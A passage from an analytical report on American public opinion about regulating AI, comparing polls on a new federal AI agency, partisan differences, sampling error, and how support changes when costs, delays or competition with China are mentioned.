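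These figures are hard to reconcile with 80% support for a new federal agency unless many people want the agency despite distrusting the government. In Fathom's survey, 49% distrusted federal agencies on AI. If the same was true of the people Maryland surveyed five months later, at least 29% of adults both distrusted federal agencies and favored creating another one. They might want a new agency because they have given up on the existing ones, or they might have endorsed it without thinking about who would run it. A pollster could find out which by asking the same people both questions and then asking why.

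Some people may consider the government less dangerous than tech companies. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 58% were more concerned about government and 35% about tech companies. Even after this shift, voters are almost evenly divided, so support for an AI agency might weaken if opponents made the debate about the size of government.

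Distrust also depends on who is president. In Fox's June 2025 poll, 52% of Republicans were confident the government could regulate AI properly, compared with 30% of Democrats. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Donald Trump, only 24% expected no difference, though the question was in a list of comparisons between the two, which probably made people answer as partisans. An agency would outlast any president, so trust in the current government does not reliably predict how people would view the agency later. It may better predict how independent they would want the agency to be.

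### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much people care about who regulates AI. Asking people directly who should regulate it doesn't show this, so they used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans.

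Each person saw nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways. They would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, either government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and they would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both. For each feature the researchers then calculated, with survey weights:

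share chosen = times people chose a proposal with the feature ÷ times they saw one

If people ignored a feature, each version of it would come out at 50%. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 points, or about 56% to 44%. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 points, roughly 51.5% to 48.5%. Americans, Chinese, Germans and Britons preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference either.

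A three-point preference is small. People chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, so a proposal's position had about four times as much influence as who would develop the rules. The order was random, so this doesn't bias the results. The preference for government was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of pairs than in the first, which implies that it was only about one point at the start and grew as people thought about the subject or got used to the task.

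This is consistent with AIPI's 62% to 24% result, because AIPI asked only about who should set and check standards, whereas respondents in the experiment could decide on other grounds. Most Americans can prefer government standards and still care more about what the standards are for. If the effect among Americans was close to the three-point average, dividing it by AIPI's 38-point gap suggests that who develops the rules decided only about 8% of their choices, though this is a rough estimate. If people care so little whether the government or the industry writes the rules, they probably don't care very much which part of the government does, which is discouraging for supporters of a new agency.

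The experiment has its own weaknesses. In the American sample, 43% failed an attention check, although the check was demanding and preferences across all countries were slightly stronger among people who passed. The term "government authorities" could mean a new agency, an existing one or a legislature. The question was also about who would develop a regulation, not who would enforce it.

Polls have mostly found no clear preference among Americans between national and international regulation, even though multinational partnerships were popular in the RAND survey. Fox News found in May 2026 that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Fathom found a somewhat larger lead, 49% to 41%, for international coordination on artificial general intelligence over keeping full American control.

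In the experiment, the preference for government over firms as the regulator was almost nine points stronger among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. The first group also put less weight on safety.

### What computer science professors chose

Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) fits that pattern. It surveyed 213 computer science professors at 65 leading American universities by email that July and August. As their first choice of overseer, 37% picked a federal agency, 22% a global organization or treaty, 16% Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. Most of the others were presumably among the one in six who thought AI shouldn't or couldn't be regulated.

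The professors differ most from the public over industry. Only 3% of them would leave regulation to the private sector, compared with the 28% of voters who chose the tech industry in Fox's poll. The professors may know the companies better, or they may have had less faith in industry because they answered in 2023. AIPI found that summer that 56% of voters supported a federal agency, but that was in response to a support-or-oppose question, while the professors' 37% is the share who made an agency their first choice among several options. These figures therefore don't show that experts were less keen on an agency than the public.

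The survey is also small. Even a random sample of 213 would have a margin of error of about ±6.5 points, and this one included only professors who chose to reply, about three per university. Axios calls the result support for a "Department of AI," and Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI*, from one of the survey's sponsors, describes the 37% as favoring a new department. Neither account lists existing agencies among the answers. Congress was an odd alternative because it would have to create any new department. A professor who wanted lawmakers to set up an agency could have chosen either answer.

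Axios cautions that computer scientists' views may reflect their understanding of technology more than expertise in politics. Whether to create a new agency or expand an existing one depends at least as much on how government works as on technology, and the survey included no experts on government.

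## Differences between Republicans and Democrats

Most Republicans and most Democrats favor a new federal AI agency, and the difference between them appears to have shrunk. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored one in February 2024, compared with 79% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats in February 2026.

| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Everyone |
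|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, registered voters | 68% | 81% | 68% | 74% |
| February 2026, adults | 79% | 85% | About 69% (estimate) | 80% |
| May–June 2026, 39 competitive states and districts | 66% to 85% | 76% to 89% | – | 75% to 83% |

The program's announcement of the 2026 results gives no figure for independents, but the other figures allow an estimate. If Republicans, Democrats and independents make up shares *r*, *d* and *i* of the sample, support among independents is:

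(80 − 79*r* − 85*d*) ÷ *i*

The estimate in the table assumes that the sample was 43% Republican, 42% Democratic and 15% independent. Those shares come closest to matching the national totals for 18 other questions in the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire from the same survey. Because the published figures are rounded and independents are a small group, any estimate from 63% to 75% would be consistent with those figures. If the sample were 40% Republican, 40% Democratic and 20% independent, the estimate would be 72%.

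Support among independents may not have changed since 2024, while it rose 11 points among Republicans and four among Democrats. Independents were also the least enthusiastic group in 2024. They favored the agency as often as Republicans did, but only about 55% of independents rated it better than "just tolerable," compared with 62% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats.

### The error on a party gap

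A gap between two parties is less certain than either party's own figure, because chance affects both. Suppose *n*ᴿ Republicans and *n*ᴰ Democrats answer a question, and shares *p*ᴿ and *p*ᴰ of them are in favor. If weighting inflates the variance by a design effect *F*, the 95% margin of error for the gap is:

1.96 × √(*F* × [*p*ᴿ(1 − *p*ᴿ) ÷ *n*ᴿ + *p*ᴰ(1 − *p*ᴰ) ÷ *n*ᴰ])

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks down its June 2026 survey by group, lists 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats. Given the survey's design effect of 1.85, the margin of error for the gap between the parties is ±10 points when support is near 50% and about ±9 when it is near 70%. A five-point gap between the parties in that survey is therefore consistent with no difference.

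Maryland's larger samples give more precise estimates. If its party shares were close to those assumed above, the margin of error is about ±5 points for the six-point gap on the agency in 2026 and about ±3 for the 12.5-point gap in 2024. The gap narrowed by 6.5 points between the two surveys, with a margin of error of nearly ±6, so the parties probably moved closer together, but perhaps by very little.

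Chance could explain much of the variation in Republican support across the competitive states and districts, as it could for the overall totals, because a district sample of 400 people might include only 170 Republicans. The range is still good evidence that a majority of Republicans in each of these states and districts favor the agency.

### Why the gap narrowed

Republicans may have changed their minds about AI. They may also trust regulators more now that a Republican president appoints them. Biden was president during the 2024 survey and Trump during the later ones. Political scientists have long found that Americans trust the federal government more when their party holds the White House.

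Both explanations predict that Republican support for an agency would rise, so the agency question can't distinguish between them. Maryland's other AI proposals are more useful, particularly because the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated several of them about six months into Trump's second term. The table lists the Republican figure first and the Democratic figure second.

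| Proposal | February 2024 | Summer 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before use | 76% / 88% | 84% / 81% | 78% / 82% |
| Audits of programs in use | 74% / 82% | 82% / 78% | 73% / 77% |
| Disclosure of training data | 67% / 81% | 77% / 76% | – |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% / 85% | 83% / 81% | 89% / 88% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 83% / 86% | 83% / 78% | 85% / 83% |
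| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 77% / 85% | 75% / 77% | 81% / 82% |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 71% / 84% | – | 78% / 82% |
| New federal agency | 68% / 81% | – | 79% / 85% |

A dash marks a proposal the program doesn't seem to have asked about. The 2025 treaty figures are from CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland.

By the summer of 2025, Republicans had overtaken Democrats in support for government tests. Republican support rose by eight points and Democratic support fell by seven, and answers on audits and training data followed the same pattern. A change of president could explain both shifts, since it would affect the parties in opposite ways. Frightening news about AI seems a less likely cause, because it's hard to see why it would have made Democrats less interested in testing.

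The ratings of the arguments also suggest that Republican support for government tests did not grow because of a change of mind about AI. Both surveys asked people to judge the same five arguments for the tests and the same five against. Someone who had become more worried about AI should find the supporting arguments more convincing and the opposing ones less so. On average, 83% of Republicans found each supporting argument convincing in both years, but the share convinced by each opposing argument rose from 59% to 68%.

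The 2025 survey began a week after the White House published an AI Action Plan that promised to cut regulation. Yet 84% of Republicans still wanted the tests, so they weren't simply following their leaders either.

This seems to be good evidence for the party-in-power explanation, but two other results don't fit it well. Republicans should have become less worried about federal officials once Trump was in charge of them, but the share convinced that federal bureaucrats would build their own bias into the tests rose from 68% to 73%. Republican support for tests had also fallen back to 78% by February 2026, under the same president, though this might be because the program had dropped its briefing and arguments by then.

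Another difficulty is that Democratic support for an agency was four points higher under Trump than under Biden. Political scientists sometimes compare public opinion to a thermostat: people want more regulation when the government regulates less, and less when it regulates more. That would explain why support for an agency rose in both parties under Trump, who prefers voluntary rules. But it would also predict a rise in Democratic support for tests and audits, and Democratic support for both fell.

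#### Different people in the sample

The biggest weakness of all these comparisons is that the program changed its sample around the same time the presidency changed hands. By summer 2025 it had moved from surveying registered voters to surveying adults and had switched to new panels.

One question suggests that this mattered a lot. In February 2024, 79% of Democrats said they had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI. In summer 2025, only 71% did. The share fell from 74% to 53% among independents and barely changed among Republicans. Americans can't have heard less about AI after another year and a half of constant news about it, so the newer sample must have contained Democrats and independents who followed the news less closely. Some of the drop in Democratic support for tests may have come from surveying different Democrats.

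In other results from 2025, party poorly predicted support for tests. Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats, but support was lower in the most Republican states (74%) than in the most Democratic ones (85%). Support varied more by education than by party. It was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among people who had not gone beyond high school. The party gap could therefore change in a new sample with a different mix of education within each party, even if nobody changed their mind.

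Between 2024 and 2026, Republican support rose relative to Democratic support on all seven proposals that the program asked about in both years, by an average of six points. The 6.5-point shift on the agency was typical, so it probably doesn't need a separate explanation. On the two deepfake rules, a Democratic lead of about two points became a Republican lead of one or two, a shift of about four points. The shift averaged about seven points on the other five proposals, most of which rely more on the judgment of officials or negotiators. This pattern is consistent with trust in the administration affecting support, although the shift on audits, which also depend on officials, was about as small as on the deepfake rules.

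The change in which party holds the presidency probably explains some of the narrowing, but the sample also changed, so it's impossible to say how much. A pollster could test the effect without waiting for another president by telling half the respondents that President Trump would appoint the agency's head and the other half that the next Democratic president would.

### How wording moves the gap

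Two sources give different party breakdowns of support for formal safety reviews in the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) June 2026 poll. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a *USA Today* article reprinted in the *Miami Herald*, reports that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal review process. AIPI's own report gives 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats.

The crosstabs show that both are correct, because AIPI asked about formal review twice. It asked people whether they supported or opposed formal review, and it also asked them to choose between formal review and "light-touch oversight." The newspaper reported the result of the forced choice but described it as a question about support. The party breakdowns for all eight of AIPI's questions on federal oversight show how much the gap between Republicans and Democrats can vary within one survey.

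| Question | Format | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review or a focus on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 62% | 74% | 70% | 12 |
| Formal review or a light touch | Forced choice | 64% | 76% | 63% | 12 |
| Required or voluntary review | Forced choice | 62% | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Forced choice | 61% | 67% | 57% | 6 |
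| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Forced choice | 77% | 82% | 74% | 5 |
| Safety tests that a bill would require | Support or oppose | 72% | 72% | 69% | 0 |
| A formal review process | Support or oppose | 66% | 64% | 65% | −2 |
| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose | 65% | 56% | 56% | −9 |

Democrats favored regulation more than Republicans did on every forced-choice question, but on none of the support-or-oppose questions. Most of the forced choices offered a lightly regulated industry as the alternative, which Democrats may have disliked. The support-or-oppose questions drew attention to the government that would do the regulating, which in June 2026 was the Trump administration.

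The three support-or-oppose questions also differ in how closely they tie the proposal to the administration. The first describes a bill in Congress, the second an executive order that "some White House officials" were considering, and the third an arrangement that the federal government had already made with AI companies. Democratic support fell from 72% to 64% to 56%, and Republican support fell from 72% to 66% to 65%. Both parties were less keen on the executive branch's proposals, but Democrats' support fell by more than twice as much. This is some of the best evidence for the party-in-power explanation, since the same people answered all three questions within two days. But the proposals themselves differed, so Democrats might have reacted to something else.

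The parties' different gender makeup would account for only about 1.5 points of the Republicans' nine-point lead in support for government testing. Women were 64% of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans, and they were nine points less likely than men to support testing.

Since each gap has a margin of about ±10, some of the variation in the table must be chance. When the same people answer two questions, the margin for the change in the gap between them is roughly:

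10 × √(2 × (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the correlation between people's answers to the two questions, which AIPI doesn't publish. If *c* is 0, the gap has to change by 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If *c* is 0.5, 10 points is enough. The gaps on the two questions about formal review differ by 14 points, so the wording probably changed the gap. Most smaller differences in the table, such as the one between 12 and 8, could easily be due to chance.

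The partisan gap also depends on whether people are grouped by party or by 2024 vote. AI Policy Institute figures allow a comparison of Kamala Harris voters and Trump voters on seven of the eight questions. Harris voters are four to eight points more supportive of regulation relative to Trump voters than Democrats are relative to Republicans. Grouping by vote widens the gap from 12 points to 16 on formal review or a light touch, and from 12 to 17 on the choice between safety review and opportunity, but narrows it from nine points to one on government testing. A journalist could therefore use the vote figures to report either agreement or division, depending on the question chosen.

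Republicans support some kinds of AI regulation more than Democrats do. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI, and 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported compulsory cybersecurity protections. The largest gap in the other direction was over a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, which 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose over no regulation. Of the policies in the survey, the ban comes closest to stopping a company from training a model, so requiring a license to train might divide the parties more than requiring a review before release. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory standards, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban.

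### The general appetite for regulation

The parties appear much further apart on broad questions about whether the government should do more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July the figures were 80% and 58%. These gaps of 24 and 22 points are among the most reliable party differences in any of the polls, because they have margins of error of about ±7 points and come from a probability panel.

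In the summer, only 9% of Republicans thought the government had gone too far, about the same as the 8% of Democrats who did. The parties differed mainly because 31% of Republicans, but just 12% of Democrats, thought the government had done about the right amount. In 2026, that answer was partly a way of approving of Trump's record. Because respondents were grading the current government, the gap is probably larger than it would be on a specific proposal such as an agency.

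Another question from the spring survey shows how readily people judge AI policy by who is in charge. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 73% of Democrats thought Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump, and 68% of Republicans thought she would have done worse. Those are large majorities, given that neither politician has a well-known record on the subject. Even so, AI regulation was the least partisan of the eight issues listed. On immigration, for example, both figures were 85%.

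In the same survey, only 15% of Republicans wanted state governments to take the lead on AI, the same share as among Democrats. This gives little support to the common assumption that Republicans would rather leave AI to the states. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose the federal government (47% to 57%) because more of them weren't sure.

Figures for independents need more care because definitions of the group vary, even within one survey. In Annenberg's May report on its spring survey, 72% of independents said the government had done too little. In its August report, the figure for the same question in the same survey was 61%. Between the two reports, the center changed how it sorted people into parties, and the number of independents grew from 115 to 162. The Republican and Democratic figures stayed the same. AIPI counts 30% of its respondents as independents, though 62%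 of those said they leaned toward a party. Maryland's independents seem to be a much smaller group with no such leaning.

Distrust of big companies may help explain why many Republicans accept regulation. In its June 2026 poll, Fox News found that Republicans were evenly split over whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Independents were split too, so the overall lead for Big Tech as the greater threat must have come mostly from Democrats. Very conservative voters still considered big government the greater threat, by 11 points. The even split among Republicans is notable because the party has campaigned against big government for decades, but it also means that about half of them might listen to an argument that an AI agency would give Washington too much power.

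### Voters and officeholders

Republican politicians seem much less interested in a new agency than Republican voters are. No survey appears to have asked members of Congress about one, so this comparison is based on bills and public statements. Of the four senators Pillsbury named as supporting an agency in May 2023, only Lindsey Graham was a Republican. Josh Hawley joined Richard Blumenthal in proposing a new oversight body that year, but their later bill, Jay Obernolte's draft and President Trump's voluntary reviews all rely on existing bodies.

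Democratic politicians have done more to promote an agency. Michael Bennet's bill, on which Maryland based its question, had only Democratic sponsors when he and Peter Welch reintroduced it in 2023. But Blumenthal and Lori Trahan, both Democrats, have also backed proposals that rely on existing bodies. Neither party's officeholders are therefore as united behind a new agency as the 85% and 79% support among voters might suggest.

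The contrast is probably weaker than it looks, because the Program for Public Consultation didn't offer voters an existing body as an alternative to a new agency. Many of the Republicans who said yes to a new agency might have preferred Obernolte's approach if they had heard of it.

Voters believe that politicians are more divided than the public. In the competitive states and districts, the Program for Public Consultation found that at least 62% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans blamed polarization on elected officials and thought that giving the public more influence would help break the deadlock. The program's surveys are a poor test of that belief because the program chose proposals that had already won support from both parties.

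A Republican member of Congress who opposes a federal AI agency may not lose much voter support. In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026), a June survey of 1,086 adult citizens, 17% thought Democrats would handle AI better, 17% chose Republicans, and the other two-thirds picked neither party. Because so few people associate AI with a party, voters have had little reason to answer a question about an AI agency along party lines.

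That could change if one party made a new agency its own cause. Maryland's question didn't mention that the idea came from a Democrat's bill, and Republican support might have been lower if it had. AIPI did name the sponsors when it asked about a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but one sponsor came from each party. That bill was supported by 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats.

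## Whether support holds when costs, delay and China are mentioned

Opponents of licensing often argue that it would hold American developers back while Chinese companies kept going. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned on Fox Business that with "an FDA for AI" the United States "could lose this AI race to China," according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). Few poll questions about licenses or an AI agency mention this risk or any other drawback, so their results may overstate the support that would remain once opponents raised these points in a political debate.

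Pollsters can test how firm support is in several ways. The mildest is to present a counterargument before people answer. A harder test makes them choose between two goals, such as safety and speed, so they have to give something up. Stating a price or delay is harder still because it tells them how much they would give up. The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment in which only some respondents see the price or delay, because the difference between the two groups shows how much it reduces support.

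| Test | A license | A new agency | AI rules in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing a counterargument | Once, in AIPI's 2023 package | Once, in Maryland's 2024 survey | Several polls |
| Choosing between two goals | None known | None known | Many polls |
| Accepting a stated price or delay | None known | None known | Only vague costs, such as "even if it slows down AI development" |
| Randomized experiment | None known | None known | One on safety and innovation, with no price |

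Poll results on AI rules in general are only a rough guide to support for licensing. Licensing would probably have a more obvious downside than most rules, because a company without a license couldn't release its model at all.

### Hearing the objections

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on its proposal for government tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people. Respondents rated five arguments for the tests and five against, and a majority found each opposing argument convincing.

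| Objection to government tests | Very convincing | Convincing in total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats could build their own bias into the tests | 25% | 69% |
| The private sector can set standards faster, and the government would slow it down | 22% | 64% |
| Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 20% | 62% |
| Too much caution would slow development, hurt innovation and raise prices for consumers | 20% | 60% |
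| The market will fix problems without a testing bureaucracy | 19% | 59% |

Even so, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them. At least 39% of the sample must have found the objection about innovation and prices convincing and still favored the tests. That is about two-thirds of the people who found it convincing. More people, between 77% and 84%, found the arguments in favor convincing. Steven Kull, director of the Program for Public Consultation, concludes in the university's announcement, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the public is wary of regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI."

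That seems a fair reading of the final vote, but the ratings are hard to interpret. One supporting argument was that caution is better "even if it means slowing down some innovation," and 84% found it convincing. So at least 44% of the sample was convinced both that caution is worth some lost innovation and that so much caution would hurt innovation. Someone could hold both views, but respondents' tendency to agree probably explains much of the overlap.

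The ratings also poorly predict who favors the tests. Republicans found the objections most convincing but were also the most in favor of the tests. Independents found the objections least convincing, yet only 63% favored the tests. They also found the arguments in favor less convincing, so the ratings may partly measure a person's general tendency to agree.

The 60% figure also doesn't measure how many people worry about higher prices, because the same objection included claims that the government should wait for evidence of harm and that AI programs are nothing like new drugs. Someone who agreed with either claim could have called the whole argument convincing without caring about prices.

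Because every respondent heard the objections, the survey can't show how much they reduced support. Support was almost the same in 2026, when respondents heard no arguments, but in 2025 the arguments in favor may have canceled out the objections. A campaign against AI regulation wouldn't present a rebuttal with each objection.

China does not appear in any of the ten arguments. The nearest equivalent in the 2025 survey is the objection that a treaty against autonomous weapons could give enemies of the United States and its allies an advantage by restraining the United States and its allies. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found each objection to the treaty convincing, but 74% still favored the treaty. However, an American license would not bind Chinese developers, while a treaty also binds other countries, at least in principle.

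The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters paired proposals with one-sentence counterarguments. Respondents supported compulsory cybersecurity protections for advanced AI by 70% to 14% after reading that critics feared "costly compliance requirements" and slower development. They supported shared international safety standards by a smaller margin, 55% to 26%, after reading a warning about China. Among people with an opinion, support was 83% for the cybersecurity protections and 68% for the international standards. The China objection may be more damaging, but the policies are very different, and that objection also raised the prospect of foreign governments influencing American companies.

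### Choosing between safety and speed

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara reports that about eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development. In May 2026, Fox asked whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. Similarly, 80% chose the public interest and 19% chose innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

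Other pollsters have found less support. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 54% of 2,000 adults preferred more government oversight with slower AI progress, while 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 which was the bigger risk, and 43% picked letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation," while 33% picked strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader."

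| Poll | Choice in favor of caution | Choice in favor of speed | Result | Caution's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% | 81% |
| Fox, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Develop AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | 80% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Review models for risks such as bioweapons | Avoid new requirements and help companies move quickly | 69% to 19% | 78% |
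| Demand Progress, October 2025 | More oversight, even if progress is slower | Faster progress, even with less oversight | 54% to 23% | 70% |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% | 57% |

Caution won every time, with 57% to 81% of the people who chose a side. Much of that range probably comes from how the pollsters described the options, since the wording can change what people expect to gain or lose from caution. AIPI's safety review option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Its AI opportunity option listed no benefits beyond companies developing AI quickly, though the introduction mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors.

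A pollster could easily tilt the same question the other way by mentioning new medicines, higher wages and a lead over China's military in the option for opportunity, and by describing review as "federal approval procedures" without mentioning bioweapons. The two policies would be the same, but it would be surprising if respondents still split 69% to 19%.

Napolitan's question mentions a frightening consequence of strict regulation and none of limited regulation, so the 10-point lead for people more worried about limited regulation is fairly impressive. But the question was about risks rather than policies, and almost a quarter of the voters were unsure. Demand Progress used the most even wording of the five, because each option names one benefit and its drawback. Its result of about 70% among those with a view is a better single estimate of how Americans weigh oversight against speed than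 Fox's 80%, although its question didn't mention China.

Fox's December question is also a weak test of support for licensing, because hardly anyone opposes being careful and a company can be careful without a regulator. In the same poll, nearly four in ten voters wanted either industry oversight or no regulation. Even if that group included everyone who preferred speed, roughly 18% of voters wanted careful development without government oversight. They count toward the eight in ten who favored careful development, but they would presumably oppose a license.

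Different voters seem to have produced Fox's two results, although both appear to measure the same opinion. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to want a slower pace. In May, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. Perhaps older voters care more about competing with China and younger ones care more about innovation. Either way, whether a voter is in the 80% depends on the alternative to caution given in the question.

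Gallup found in 2025 that Americans would keep rules for AI safety and security even if development slowed. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the share as 80%. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Its question was about maintaining rules, which implies that they already exist, and people are usually more willing to keep an existing protection than to add a new one. A licensing requirement would be new, so the result may overstate support for it.

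### How much the race with China matters

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar attitude. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 43% said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. That leaves up to 78% who thought it at least somewhat important. Gallup and Pew may well have found the same opinion, since Pew's 43% excludes people who thought American leadership was only somewhat important.

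*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October 2026 AP-NORC poll that asked how important several goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar ranking in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations with an interest in stricter AI rules. China comes lower on these lists, but neither poll shows what people would give up to stay ahead. Someone who considers human control vital and competition merely important might still object to a rule that gave China the lead.

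Questions that make people choose are more useful. TIME reported in 2024 that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans in an AIPI poll preferred a careful approach over being first. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. The article doesn't give the size of that majority.

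The Politico Poll's September results were less favorable to regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable to reduce that risk. Change Research presented losing the lead as a possible result of stricter rules, whereas Politico presented falling behind as a possible result of slowing down. People may accept stricter rules because they doubt that the rules would really have that effect, but falling behind is harder to dismiss when the proposal is to slow down.

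The conservative America's New Majority Project measured the biggest effect of the China argument. Its 2024 survey asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Developing AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |

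The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. Asking the same people twice can bias the result in either direction. Some may have changed their answer because they guessed that the pollster wanted a new one, and others may have kept their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent. The result is still a useful warning, since a single line of argument removed almost two-thirds of the lead. Support for speed did not exceed a third, even though the poll's sponsor favors the China argument.

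TechNet's arguments for a single national AI policy, including one about foreign adversaries, raised support by only four points. But most respondents already favored the policy, so TechNet had fewer people left to persuade. Its question was also about which level of government should make the rules, and someone who worries about China can still want those rules to be strict.

Many people who care about strategic advantage seem to regard safety review as a way to protect it. In AIPI's June survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate. Since 69% chose safety review over AI opportunity, at least 40% of voters chose both review and strategic advantage. The argument that regulation helps China will persuade these voters only if they come to see a license as a delay rather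 than a security measure.

The parties also seem to differ more over China than over innovation. In Fox's May 2026 poll, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put the public interest ahead of innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Goddard notes that Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead over other countries. Even so, Swartz reports that more Republicans favored stricter rules than opposed them when Change Research mentioned the possible loss of that lead.

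### "Even if it slows down AI development"

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, found that 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," while 9% opposed it. A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal on October 1, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), reported this as support for "independent safety benchmarks" that might slow AI development.

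Quinnipiac described the trade-off vaguely, without saying how much development would slow, for how long, or what anyone would lose as a result. It also didn't say who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them. The 86% therefore isn't support for a license, or even necessarily for a government regulator, since a private body could set the standards.

Mentioning a slowdown seems to have barely reduced support in Quinnipiac's poll. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, only three points more than in Quinnipiac's poll. Verasight also found 80% support for federal authority to block a risky system, which is closer to a license than anything Quinnipiac asked about. Nobody seems to have repeated the blocking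 question with a cost mentioned.

Many respondents may not see a slowdown as a drawback. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. To these people, "even if it slows down AI development" describes a second benefit of the standards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that nearly three-quarters of adults support "slow, heavily regulated" development, but some of them may have liked the slowness at least as much as the regulation. A real test would mention something people would mind, such as higher prices or a long wait for a better medical tool.

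Safety standards would probably make it harder to stay ahead of China, a goal Quinnipiac asked about separately. Claims Journal reports that 69% thought it important, but that it is unclear how people rank it against safety. At least 55% must have both held that view and supported the safety standards. They might change their minds about one if they had to choose.

Fathom made the most systematic attempt to test support when costs are mentioned. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 2,036 people first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then saw principles with a cost attached, and finally chose between competing positions. Of these respondents, 86% considered verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Fathom says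 support "barely moved" when costs were added.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. People who had just called a principle important would have looked inconsistent if they dropped it a few minutes later, and neither cost fell on them personally. Fathom also has an interest in the result, because it promotes verification.

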